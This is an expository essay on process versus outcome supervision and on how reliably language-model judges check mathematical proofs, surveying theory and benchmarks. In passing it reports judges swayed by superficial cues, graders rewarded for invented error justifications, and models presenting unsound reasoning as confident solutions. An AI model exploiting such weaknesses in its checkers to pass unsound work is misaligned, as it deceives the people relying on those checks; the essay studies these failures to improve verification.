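*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes doesn't take vastly more data than learning from step labels, though many researchers had assumed it must. The paper treats reasoning as H steps. At each step the model is in some state, takes an action and earns a reward. The learner receives every reward under process supervision, but only their total under outcome supervision. It starts with a set of candidate functions, each of which assigns a reward to every possible step, and picks the one whose totals best fit the data.

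Let J(π) be the true total reward that a policy π (a way of choosing steps) earns on average, and Ĵ(π) the total that the learned function predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) × √( C × log(M/δ) / N )

where N is the number of labeled solutions and M the number of candidate functions. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often π takes a given action in a given state and how often the policy that produced the data did so.

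For a fixed error, N grows with H³, so twice as many steps need about eight times as many solutions. That is a large increase, but it can still be manageable. Earlier analyses compared whole solutions instead of single steps, which can make the ratio enormous. If π always takes an action that appears in the data only half the time at each of 30 steps, the ratio for the whole solution is 2³⁰, or about a billion. In the simplest case, where the state doesn't depend on earlier actions, the ratio for each step is 2.

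Surprisingly, the learner can manage with only totals. If it overrates step 5 by 0.4 and underrates step 12 by 0.4, the errors cancel and the total is still right. But if many different first halves lead to the same intermediate state, the overrated step will sometimes come before a second half that doesn't contain the underrated one, and the total will then be wrong. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any gap in practice between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in outcome labels.

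Their conditions fit written reasoning poorly. The true reward function must be among the candidates, and the outcome must be the sum of the step rewards, whereas a proof is valid only if every step is. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but all 100 are right only about 37% of the time. Training on the sum can therefore favor solutions that are almost entirely correct but still invalid.

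Coverage is the bigger problem, because the argument about first and second halves needs states that recur. For a language model the state is usually all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge, in their analysis of a related training method, that step-level coverage is then essentially no better than coverage of whole solutions. Their theorem therefore removes a supposed barrier in principle, but it doesn't show that outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels for ordinary chains of reasoning.

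Later work found cases in which outcome labels are much worse than step labels. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that chooses what to try next. They again found the two kinds of feedback almost equivalent when coverage is good. But they also constructed two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards and exponentially in d with outcome rewards, where d is the number of dimensions of the reward function.

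Emadi treats different wordings of the same mathematical content as one state and finds another obstacle: later steps blur the effect of an early one. Let η be the share of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step that remains after each later step. In a solution of H steps, the number of outcomes needed to judge step t then grows at least as fast as (1/η)^(H−t). In one of Emadi's examples, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7.

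How fast the signal fades depends on what the label measures. If the label comes from an answer check and the model often recovers from early mistakes, η is small. If it comes from a reliable judge that fails every solution containing a wrong step, no later step can undo the failure. If each step then has a 2% chance of introducing a new error, η is 0.98, and the same million labels reach back about 570 steps. This fits the finding in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that one label per solution was more useful when it came from judging the reasoning than from checking the answer.

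### Why this does not locate an error in a given trace

Even where the conditions hold, the theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie limits the error in an average total, but not in any one step's score. Suppose that in the training data the step "divide by x" is always followed by "so x = 4". A function that scores these steps 0 and 1 fits the totals as well as one that scores them 1 and 0, but only the first marks the right step as faulty. More data of the same kind won't help. The average can also hide rare flaws. If totals lie between 0 and 1 and a fallacy occurs in one solution in a thousand, a checker that always misses it will be off by at most 0.001 in the average total.

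Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, address the location of errors more directly. Their model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts, labels each step and predicts whether the solution as a whole is correct. Training rewards only this last prediction. They prove a lower bound on how much information the written thoughts contain about the true step labels:

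information about the steps ≥ U − h(e) − V

U is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model starts writing, and h(e) is the entropy of the model's error rate e, which is small when the model is rarely wrong. V is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if all the step labels were known. Wrong predictions therefore weaken the bound, as do tasks where the outcome depends on more than whether the steps are right.

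The bound is weak. An outcome has only two values, so the right-hand side can never exceed one bit, and thoughts consisting only of the word "right" or "wrong" would satisfy the bound. Identifying the first error in a 10-step solution, or reporting that there is none, can take up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits.

In practice, the training worked much better than the bound guarantees. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters went from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. Two older methods, which also learn step scores from outcomes but don't write out thoughts, reached 45.3 and 41.5 with 197,000 solutions. The gain depended on the written thoughts. A related model improved by 13.9 points on ProcessBench when it wrote its thoughts first, but by only 0.7 when Fan and colleagues had it output only the labels.

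But another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got quickly and steadily better at predicting outcomes, while its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that it had learned a shortcut for telling that a solution was wrong without working out where. Outcome labels can evidently produce a good step-level checker if the model already tends to check step by step, but accuracy on whole solutions doesn't prove that a model can locate errors.

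### A valid step and a useful step

A further difficulty is that "good step" has two meanings. A step is valid if it follows from what came before. It is useful if it makes a right answer more likely. The equation x² = 4x is enough to separate the two:

| Step | Task | Valid? | Effect on the chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate x² = 4x | Either | Yes | None |
| Factor into x(x − 4) = 0 | Count the solutions | Yes | Raises it |
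| Divide both sides by x | Find the largest solution | No | Raises it, since x = 4 follows at once |
| Divide both sides by x | Count the solutions | No | Lowers it |

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards should measure how useful a step is for finding a right answer. They point out that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to one. They define a step's progress as the chance of eventual success after the step minus the chance before it. Monte Carlo labels estimate only the chance after the step.

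Suppose a search has two unfinished solutions. A new step lowers the first solution's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, and another raises the second's from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by chance of success puts the first solution ahead, although its latest step did harm. Progress scores measure the change each step makes, here −0.05 and +0.20, so the helpful step scores higher. Setlur and colleagues use both quantities together. In their experiments, searching this way was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions.

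A step's progress, unlike its validity, also depends on which model finishes the solution. Nearly every step gets a progress of zero if that model is very strong, because it can succeed after almost any step, or very weak, because it fails after almost any step. Setlur and colleagues found that the most useful model for finishing solutions lies between these extremes, and can even be weaker than the model being trained.

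Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that if progress under any fixed policy is used as the step reward, the policy that maximizes total progress is also the best policy for the original reward. This holds because a new policy's expected total progress equals its improvement over the fixed policy. They also prove that using the plain chance of success as the step reward can lead to a worse policy. However, if the original reward only checks the answer, an ideal progress score will reward the invalid division by x when the task is to find the largest solution. Progress is probably the better choice for a developer who wants more right answers, but someone who wants to know whether the argument holds needs a judgment of validity.

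### The arithmetic of many checks

A checker that judges validity still makes mistakes, and it is more likely to make at least one in a longer proof. If it wrongly flags each sound step with probability f, independently of the others, a sound proof of n steps passes with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. With a false alarm rate of 2% per step, a sound 30-step proof passes about 55% of the time. For 95% of such proofs to pass, the rate would have to be below 0.2%.

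False alarms also inflate the detection rate. Suppose a 30-step proof has one bad step, which the checker catches half the time. False alarms on the other 29 steps raise the rejection rate to about 72%. Many of those rejections are for the wrong reason, which is one argument for testing whether a checker finds the faulty step.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated readings of a whole proof. Under the any-flag rule, k independent readings that each catch a flaw with probability d catch it with probability 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ. Eight readings with d = 0.3 catch it 94% of the time. If each reading also has a 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, the eight together reject about 34% of sound proofs (1 − 0.95⁸). Requiring at least two flags out of eight lowers the detection rate to 74% but cuts the false rejection rate to about 6%.

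All of this assumes independent errors, and readings by the same model are unlikely to be independent. For example, the 30% average could come from two kinds of flaw. The model might catch the first kind, a third of all flaws, 90% of the time and always miss the second. Eight readings would then catch about 33% of flaws, and eight hundred would catch no more. Correlation also limits the damage from false alarms. If the model always rejects the same 5% of sound proofs, eight readings still reject only 5%, rather than the 34% expected with independent errors.

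Emadi gives a general limit for averages over repeated runs, such as the share of readings that reject a proof. If any two runs have a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of runs is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, or four when ρ = 0.25. This fits the experiments in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), where the detection rate at a fixed limit on false rejections rose with more readings and then leveled off. To get past such a plateau, a developer needs checks that fail in different ways, for instance because they look at different parts of the proof.

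### How many solutions a person must read

Whether a detection rate is good enough depends on how rare valid solutions are. Nie and colleagues consider a setting in which a checker filters solutions and a human expert reviews all those that pass. Let p be the share of valid solutions, D the detection rate and F the false rejection rate. Out of all solutions, a share p(1 − F) is valid and passes, and a share (1 − p)(1 − D) is flawed and passes. Dividing everything that passes by the valid part gives the number of reviews per valid solution found:

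reviews per valid solution = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − D) / (p(1 − F))

If 100 of 2,000 solutions (5%) are valid, a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of valid solutions (F = 5%) passes 95 of the 100. If it catches 40% of flawed solutions (D = 40%), it also passes 1,140 of the 1,900 flawed ones, so the expert reads 1,235 solutions to find 95 valid ones, or 13 for each. With D = 60%, it passes 760 flawed solutions, and the expert reads 9 solutions for each valid one. If only 1% of solutions are valid and D = 40%, the expert reads more than 60 for each valid one.

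The rules for combining readings look different in these terms. The next table again uses independent readings with a detection rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 5%, and p = 5%:

| Rule | Reviews per valid solution found | Valid solutions kept, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 20 | 100 |
| One reading | 15 | 95 |
| Eight readings, any flag rejects | 2.7 | 66 |
| Eight readings, two flags reject | 6.1 | 94 |

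The any-flag rule saves the most work but discards a third of the valid solutions, and the formula omits that loss. In research, a discarded solution may be an important discovery. Nie and colleagues therefore set an upper limit on F and then maximize D. With the correlated errors described above, eight readings under the any-flag rule would cut the load only from 15 to about 14. The formula also assumes that the expert is always right and that every review takes the same effort, though a subtle flaw surely takes longer to find than an obvious one.

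### Checking a proof in blocks

A checker that reads an entire proof must keep track of more as the proof grows. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that this can sometimes be avoided. They divide a proof into blocks, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them in ordinary language. A block may use the conclusions of other blocks, as long as the references aren't circular, and it may inherit assumptions from a larger section, such as "let S be a vector space".

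To check a block, the model reads the block, the assumptions it inherits, and the premises and conclusions of the blocks it uses. The model takes those conclusions as given but must check that their premises hold at the point of use, which should catch a theorem used outside its conditions. The proof passes only if every block passes.

Let L be the maximum length of a block's parts and S the maximum number of levels from which it can inherit assumptions. A block uses at most L others, since naming each takes at least one character. The model therefore reads at most L pieces for the blocks it uses, S for the inherited assumptions and one for the block itself, each of length at most L. The theorem states that a fixed-size model can check a proof of n blocks in n calls, each with a context of at most

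c × L × (L + S + 1)

where c is a constant that depends on the checking procedure. The number of blocks does not appear in the bound. For example, a block that uses three others and inherits from three levels needs at most seven pieces. At 2,000 characters each, that is 14,000 characters, whether the proof has ten blocks or a thousand.

The theorem assumes that a good split already exists, with short blocks and few levels of inherited assumptions, and that the time to check a block grows only in proportion to the block's context. Usually a language model produces the split by rewriting the original proof. If the rewrite repairs a gap without flagging it, every block may pass although the original is flawed, and if it garbles a sound step, the checker will reject a proof that was correct. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful rewrite is hard to produce and suggest training models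 to write proofs in blocks from the start.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the verdict on any block is right. The reason to expect better accuracy from splitting a proof is that language models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. A finer split shortens each input but adds chances for a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 2% per block, a sound proof passes 82% of the time if it has 10 blocks and 13% of the time if it has 100.

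In principle, a checker with a small context can reject a solution that derives "n is even" in line 4 and "n is odd" in line 14 without comparing the two lines. If both claims rest on the same consistent assumptions, at least one of the derivations contains an invalid step, and a checker that judges every block correctly will catch it. Real checkers miss some invalid steps, however, and the contradiction may be easier to notice than the mistake that caused it. A checker that sees only one block at a time can't use the contradiction as a clue.

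## What answer checks and whole-answer judges let through in hand-graded solutions

The examples above use invented detection rates. To measure real ones, someone has to read solutions in full and decide whether the reasoning holds. Several research groups have done this, nearly always in mathematics, and compared the human grades with answer checks and language-model judges.

### Right answers with unsound reasoning

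Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions to 204 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Both are open models from early 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded the reasoning in three rounds, with a different annotator in each. They accepted a solution only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. Of the 204 problems, 146 ask for an answer and the rest for a proof. The results for the 146 were:

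| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 (54%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 (58%) |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 (50%) |

So 88 of the 146 solutions were flawed, and an answer check would reject only the 29 with a wrong answer. That is a detection rate of 33%. (The paper's text gives 57.7% as the share of flawed solutions for OpenMathReasoning, but according to its own table this is the share of sound ones.)

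Some of the flaws are obvious. One solution evaluates an expression about a triangle with a side of unknown length x, greater than 5. It arrives at 5(x − 3)/(x − 5) and then gives the value as 3, which is the right answer, but the two are equal only if x = 0. Another problem gives one value of a function f and two inequalities, and the task is to find f(2016)/2016. The solution assumes that f is quadratic, fits the coefficients and gets 504, which is also right. The annotators classed 60% of the flawed solutions as logical fallacies and 34% as guesses.

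Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, found smaller but still substantial gaps. Their 13 graders, who had all taken part in the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs by six models. One part of the corpus has 438 solutions to 112 problems from 2025 contests that ask only for an answer. The team kept only solutions with the right answer, and the graders then checked the reasoning. Requiring a valid proof lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%, although the two had found the right answer about equally often. o3 gave a valid proof for 59.5% of its answers. It is unclear from the paper whether this is a share of all its answers or only of the right ones, so roughly 30% to 40% of its right answers lacked a valid proof. These models, too, date from the first half of 2025.

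Some of o3's rejected proofs may have been terse rather than wrong. The grading rules forgave small slips, but a solution failed if it called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious, or if it left out long algebra. Because the prompt had warned the models not to skip steps, the graders assumed that a model skipped a step only when it did not know how to derive it. This rule is sensible for grading proofs, but it means that "no valid proof" can include skipped steps as well as logical errors.

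Flawed reasoning behind right answers becomes more common as problems get harder. Zhang and colleagues had people check right-answer solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They found errors in about 5% of the solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K, 12% for MATH, 27% for OlympiadBench and 43% for Omni-MATH. The 0 out of 13 for IMO problems in *Right Is Not Enough* fits this trend, and Dekoninck and colleagues also found more invalid proofs on harder problems. This is probably because a model can often guess the answer to a hard contest problem from small cases or symmetry, while the difficulty lies in the proof. Uesato and colleagues' low error rates, mentioned earlier, came from grade-school arithmetic, where such shortcuts are rare.

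The percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which solve far harder problems, but the link with difficulty probably still holds. A model that makes few errors on contest problems may still reach right answers through unsound reasoning on problems near the limit of its ability, where people most need a checker.

### How often judges agree with expert graders

Unlike an answer check, a whole-answer judge reads the reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues tested several judges on 292 proofs, of which 36% were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would be 64% accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 89.3% with one reading and 90.8% with a majority vote over five readings. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85.4% with one reading, and the older GPT-4.1 reached only 61.4%, which is worse than rejecting every proof.

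For comparison, two human graders agreed on 90.4% of the roughly 500 proofs that both had graded. The paper therefore describes language models as human-level judges. If p is the chance that a grader is wrong, and graders err independently, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 5%

If a grader is wrong with probability p and GPT-5's majority vote is independently wrong with probability q, they agree with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) + pq. Setting this to 0.908 gives q ≈ 5% as well. With only 292 proofs, though, the margin of error runs from about 1% to 8%. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because most graders worked with a list of possible problems that another OpenAI model, o4-mini, wrote for each proof. But after introducing these lists, the team found no significant change in how often graders agreed with o4-mini.

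The judges were less accurate on harder material. On 560 proofs from the Putnam, a contest for university students, accuracy with one reading fell to 83.6% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some models also judged their own proofs less accurately than those by other models. o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of those by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini showed smaller drops, and a Qwen model showed none. This matters because the easiest way to check a solution is to ask the model that wrote it.

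*QEDBENCH* has 272 university mathematics problems in ten fields, including differential equations and graph theory. Five models from 2025 wrote the proofs, and 48 experts with PhD-level training graded more than 1,300 of them on a six-level scale from 0 to 1. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. A score of 0.9 or more counts as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

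GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge that matched the experts best overall, still passed 38.0% of the proofs that they had failed. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them. These figures come from the rubric that the experts themselves used. The judges also graded with a stricter one, which penalizes advanced theorems used without derivation. Their scores on that rubric, converted to detection and false rejection rates, were:

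| Judge | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 65.6% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.9% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 60.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.9% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 40.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.9% | 3.4% |

Judges that catch more flawed proofs usually reject more sound ones too, so part of the difference between them reflects strictness rather than skill. The stricter rubric had little effect. For GPT-5.2 Pro, it raised the detection rate by less than four percentage points, and the correlation with the experts' scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

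Whether a judge scores too high or too low also depends on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 below the experts. The paper suggests that experts in complex analysis accept unstated steps in standard calculations, while the models penalize them. Applying the same correction for leniency everywhere would therefore make some judges less accurate in some fields.

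These detection rates may understate what the judges can do. In the main runs, a judge had to give its score first and could explain it only afterwards, so a model without internal reasoning could not work through the proof before scoring it. The paper also mentions runs in which judges could write an analysis first, but gives no detection rates for them.

Assigning partial grades is even harder for judges. IMO-GradingBench, which Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, contains 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems. The judge sees only the problem and the solution, and must grade the solution as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The best model tested matched the human grade only a little over half the time. In the same work, an automatic grader with access to reference solutions and marking guidelines produced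 average scores for each model that correlated above 0.9 with human averages. Errors on individual solutions can cancel out in an average, so a grader that ranks models well may still be unreliable for deciding whether a particular proof is correct.

One study found that GPT-5 judged proofs with near-human accuracy, while *QEDBENCH* found that GPT-5.2 Pro missed more than a third of flawed proofs. Their overall accuracy was nonetheless similar, at 83.6% for GPT-5 on Putnam proofs and 81.6% for GPT-5.2 Pro on the stricter rubric. About two-thirds of the *QEDBENCH* proofs are sound, so a judge can miss many flawed ones and still have a respectable accuracy. University-level material and being asked for only a score probably explain much of the remaining difference.

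### Missing premises

One proposed cause of missed errors is that a judge fills gaps in a solution from its own knowledge. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its synthetic logic puzzles, in which a model must derive a conclusion from listed facts and rules and cite what it used at each step. One puzzle included the rule that A and B together imply C. QwQ-32B cited A and B but not the rule, and concluded C. The language-model judges accepted the step, but Prover9, a program that checks formal proofs, rejected it because C does not follow from A and B alone.

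The premise was available in the puzzle, so a teacher might consider its omission harmless. Leaving out a premise is more serious when the problem doesn't grant it. One *QEDBENCH* problem concerns the dual of a graph drawn in the plane, a second graph that has one vertex for each region of the first. The required correspondence holds only if the original graph is connected, and one solution never stated this condition. A human expert gave the solution 0.5. A Claude model gave it 0.9, a passing score, and called the construction mathematically sound. The model's written justification doesn't show whether it assumed the graph was connected, as graphs in textbooks usually are, or missed the condition.

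Wu and colleagues also measured agreement with human annotators, who were four of the paper's co-authors. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged the proofs itself, with access to reference proofs, it agreed with the annotators on 71.5% of whole proofs. When it only translated the steps into formal logic and Prover9 checked them, agreement rose to 95.2%. So the model could usually represent what each step claimed but was much less reliable at deciding whether the claim followed. These figures cover all kinds of error, not only missing premises.

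In another example, the DeepSeek judge rejected a valid step that compressed several inferences into one, an error that a tendency to fill gaps can't explain. The judge seems to have had trouble telling whether a step follows, both accepting invalid steps and rejecting valid ones. Formal logic also makes checking unusually easy, since these puzzles are far simpler to translate into Prover9's language than a typical olympiad proof.

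### Errors that don't lower the grade

Some judges in *QEDBENCH* identified a serious error and still graded generously. One analysis problem asked for a function that belongs to exactly one space in an infinite family of function spaces, but the proposed function also belonged to many others. GPT-5.2 Pro explained this correctly and still gave the solution 0.5 for establishing part of the claim. It also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to several submissions that consisted of the restated problem and an error message from a failed request, even though it noted that they contained no mathematical argument.

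These odd examples are weaker evidence than they look, because a score of 0.5 is far below the passing mark, so the judge rejected these solutions. Such grades inflate averages and would reward a model in training for writing nothing, but they do not add to the 38% of flawed proofs that passed. A more relevant finding is that, in the runs with written analysis, judges often identified substantial errors and still gave a passing or overly generous grade, though the paper does not count these cases.

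*QEDBENCH* tried a plain pass-or-fail question, which leaves no room for partial credit, but lenient judges such as Llama 4 Maverick still passed many proofs that the experts had failed. Partial credit is therefore not the whole problem. A developer could instead have a program derive the verdict from the judge's list of errors, but this would help only if the list were reliable.

### Polished form

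Models produce confident, well-formatted text even when they cannot solve a problem. Dekoninck and colleagues looked at more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 in which the model wrote that it could not solve the problem. All but five of those were by o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly cited one geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist at points where it seemed unable to continue. The citation appears in over 15 solutions, many of them to problems unrelated to geometry.

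It is less clear that such polish misleads judges. *QEDBENCH* compared the judges' scores with the density of mathematical typesetting in a proof. The correlation was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, and there was no significant effect for GPT-5.2 Pro. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores, and dense proofs may also have been better. Formatting can explain only a small part of Llama 4 Maverick's 74.8%.

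Mahdavi and colleagues found that superficial features of the text can also make a judge look better than it is. They trained a small classifier on numerical summaries of the texts in the Open Proof Corpus, and it reached 75.3% accuracy on the 292 test proofs, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. They also tried a simple rule that ignores the mathematics. It rejects a proof if the problem mentions a triangle, and accepts any other proof only if it contains a line of three hyphens. This rule reached 65.1%. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which use such lines to separate sections, wrote more correct proofs than other models.

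The rule is only one point better than rejecting everything, so its success is not very striking. The classifier's result is more worrying because it suggests that a judge with 75% accuracy on this test may have learned little more than which model wrote the proof and how hard the topic is. GPT-5's 89% is well above the accuracy reached using these cues, but some of its correct verdicts could still depend on them.

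### Length and knowledge of the solution

If judges lose track of long arguments, their accuracy should fall as solutions get longer. *Right Is Not Enough* gives some evidence that it does. When asked for one verdict on the whole solution, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score for finding flawed solutions of 83.3 on solutions of more than seven steps and 66.7 on those of more than nine. The score also fell for o1-mini (60.6 to 44.4) and QwQ-32B (72.2 to 66.7), but it rose for Qwen3-32B (80.0 to 85.7). Only about a quarter of the solutions had more than seven steps, and none had more than 13, so a few verdicts could produce these changes. Harder problems also tend to have longer solutions, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

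A judge might also miss an error because it cannot solve the problem itself. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this by giving eight judges a reference solution along with the proof. The changes in accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points, and none was significant. Having a correct solution apparently does little to help a judge decide whether a different argument is valid, at least for contest problems.

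Judges may also favor solutions from related models, but the evidence is mixed. The drop in accuracy on a model's own proofs could mean that a judge overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. *QEDBENCH* estimated how much a judge favors solutions from its own model family, after adjusting for the experts' score and the judge's general strictness. The largest effect was +0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, for Gemini, and the other effects were slightly negative.

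### A prompt that lists the errors to look for

Guo and colleagues tried to improve judges by changing the prompt in two ways. The first change adds a list of common errors to check for: guessing from examples, unsystematic trial and error, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and logical fallacies. The model must explain why each error it finds is an error in this solution. The second change is to check one step per request. Each request includes the problem, the previous steps, the current step and the later steps. The model may use the later steps to understand where the solution is going, but must judge the current step only by what came before it. The solution passes only if every step does. A program merges very short steps with their neighbors, then sends the requests in parallel.

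They tested each change alone and both together. The scores are ordinary F1 with "flawed" as the positive class:

| Judge model | One verdict | One verdict, error list | Step by step | Step by step, error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

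Combining the error list with going step by step worked best for all four models. For three of them, the list alone helped more than going step by step alone, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash the list accounted for nearly the whole gain. The list may help partly because it tells the judge what the annotators counted as wrong. Without it, a judge might reasonably pass a solution that finds the right answer by testing a few cases, because the problem only asked for an answer.

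Among the 146 answer-finding problems, 60% of the solutions were flawed, so a judge that rejected everything would get an F1 of about 75. Most of the scores in the table are lower than that. F1 favors judges that reject solutions more readily, and both changes probably have that effect. Mahdavi and colleagues tested step-based judging on other data and found no improvement.

### Training better judges

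Mahdavi and colleagues studied how much prompts and training can improve a whole-answer judge. They had an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judge 204 proofs from the 2025 rounds of three contests, taking the majority vote of five readings of each proof. With a general-purpose prompt adapted from ProcessBench, the judge accepted almost every sound proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were sound. The prompt from the Open Proof Corpus raised this share to 23%. The prompt that Huang and Yang wrote for their olympiad pipeline raised it to 58%, and the judge accepted 87% of all the sound proofs.

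They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. The model wrote several judgments of each proof and received a reward whenever its verdict matched the human label. With the corpus's own prompt, the share of accepted proofs that were sound rose from 23% to 54%, and the model still accepted 95% of the sound ones. The choice of prompt also mattered much less after training.

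A further test casts doubt on what the judge had learned from training. Mahdavi and colleagues took 19 hard problems with known answers and collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. A solution with a wrong answer must contain an error, so this test needs no human grader. Before training, 60.4% of the solutions the judge accepted had the right answer, and after training 62.6% did. Meanwhile, the share of right-answer solutions it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. Because there were equal numbers of both kinds, these figures imply that the share of wrong-answer solutions it accepted fell from about 44% to 10%.

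The trained judge was therefore far stricter, but hardly better at telling the two kinds apart. Some of the right-answer solutions surely deserved rejection, so the fall to 17% isn't all error. Still, a judge that followed the mathematics better should have accepted a clearly higher proportion of right answers. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training mainly taught the model to recognize a poor style of proof, such as missing justifications, and to set its threshold better.

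Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a similar way. Its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8% on proofs like those it had trained on, but only from 72.1% to 75.0% on Putnam proofs. This also suggests that much of the gain was specific to the training data.

The reward in both experiments depends only on the verdict. A judge can earn it by rejecting a flawed proof for an imaginary reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) address this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which is probably the strongest case for whole-answer judges. Their grader reads a proof, writes out the issues it finds and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model then reads the proof together with this critique and rates whether the issues are real and justify the score. The grader's reward is, apart from a check of the format,

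(1 − |grader's score − expert's score|) × rating of the critique

Suppose an expert and the grader both give a proof 0, but the grader cites an error that doesn't exist. The first factor is 1 because the scores match. If the second model rates the critique 0, the reward is 0, so the grader gets no reward for a correct score with a false justification.

With this addition, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. The ratings come from the second model, and the grader was trained to earn high ratings of this kind, so the increase is not independent evidence that the issues are real. In later rounds, the team replaced the experts' scores with agreement among many critiques and ratings, a method similar to the consensus filtering described earlier. The team also used the grader to train a model that writes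 proofs. Using a lot of computation to write, check and revise its proofs, that model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. A grader that gave mostly arbitrary rewards is very unlikely to have contributed to this result, though the score doesn't show how much the grader contributed.

This design also makes the whole-answer judge more like a step-level critic. The judge still reads the proof in one go and gives one score, but it must identify specific errors that another model can check.

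### Choosing among several proofs

A judge that is unreliable on single proofs can still help choose among several. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs per problem and then select one. Without selection, 26% of its proofs were correct. When o4-mini judged each proof separately and picked one it considered correct or scored highest, about 36% of the selected proofs were correct. When it compared the proofs in pairs and ranked them by the results, 47% were correct.

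Comparing proofs avoids the need to set a threshold for calling one correct. A judge that is too lenient may mark all eight proofs correct but can still pick the better of two. But a ranking always has a winner, even if all eight proofs are wrong, and more than half of the selected proofs were incorrect. Finding out whether the winner is sound takes a separate check.

A knockout tournament among n proofs takes n − 1 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. For eight proofs, that is seven comparisons versus 28. On the 60 problems for which people had graded all eight proofs, comparing every pair was only about three percentage points better than the knockout. Mahdavi and colleagues got the best results for the computation used by combining knockout tournaments with separate judgments of each proof. Averaging the scores of different judge models generally did no better than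 using the best one alone.

### What human grades can't settle

All these results treat the human grade as the truth. When two graders of the Open Proof Corpus disagreed, it was usually because one had overlooked an error, not because the rules were unclear. If both overlook an error, the proof counts as correct, and a judge that finds the error is marked wrong. The nine critical errors that Huang, Tang and colleagues found among 20 supposedly false rejections by GPT-5, mentioned earlier, are of this kind. With grader error rates of around 5%, a perfect judge would score only about 95%, so the test can't reliably rank the best judges.

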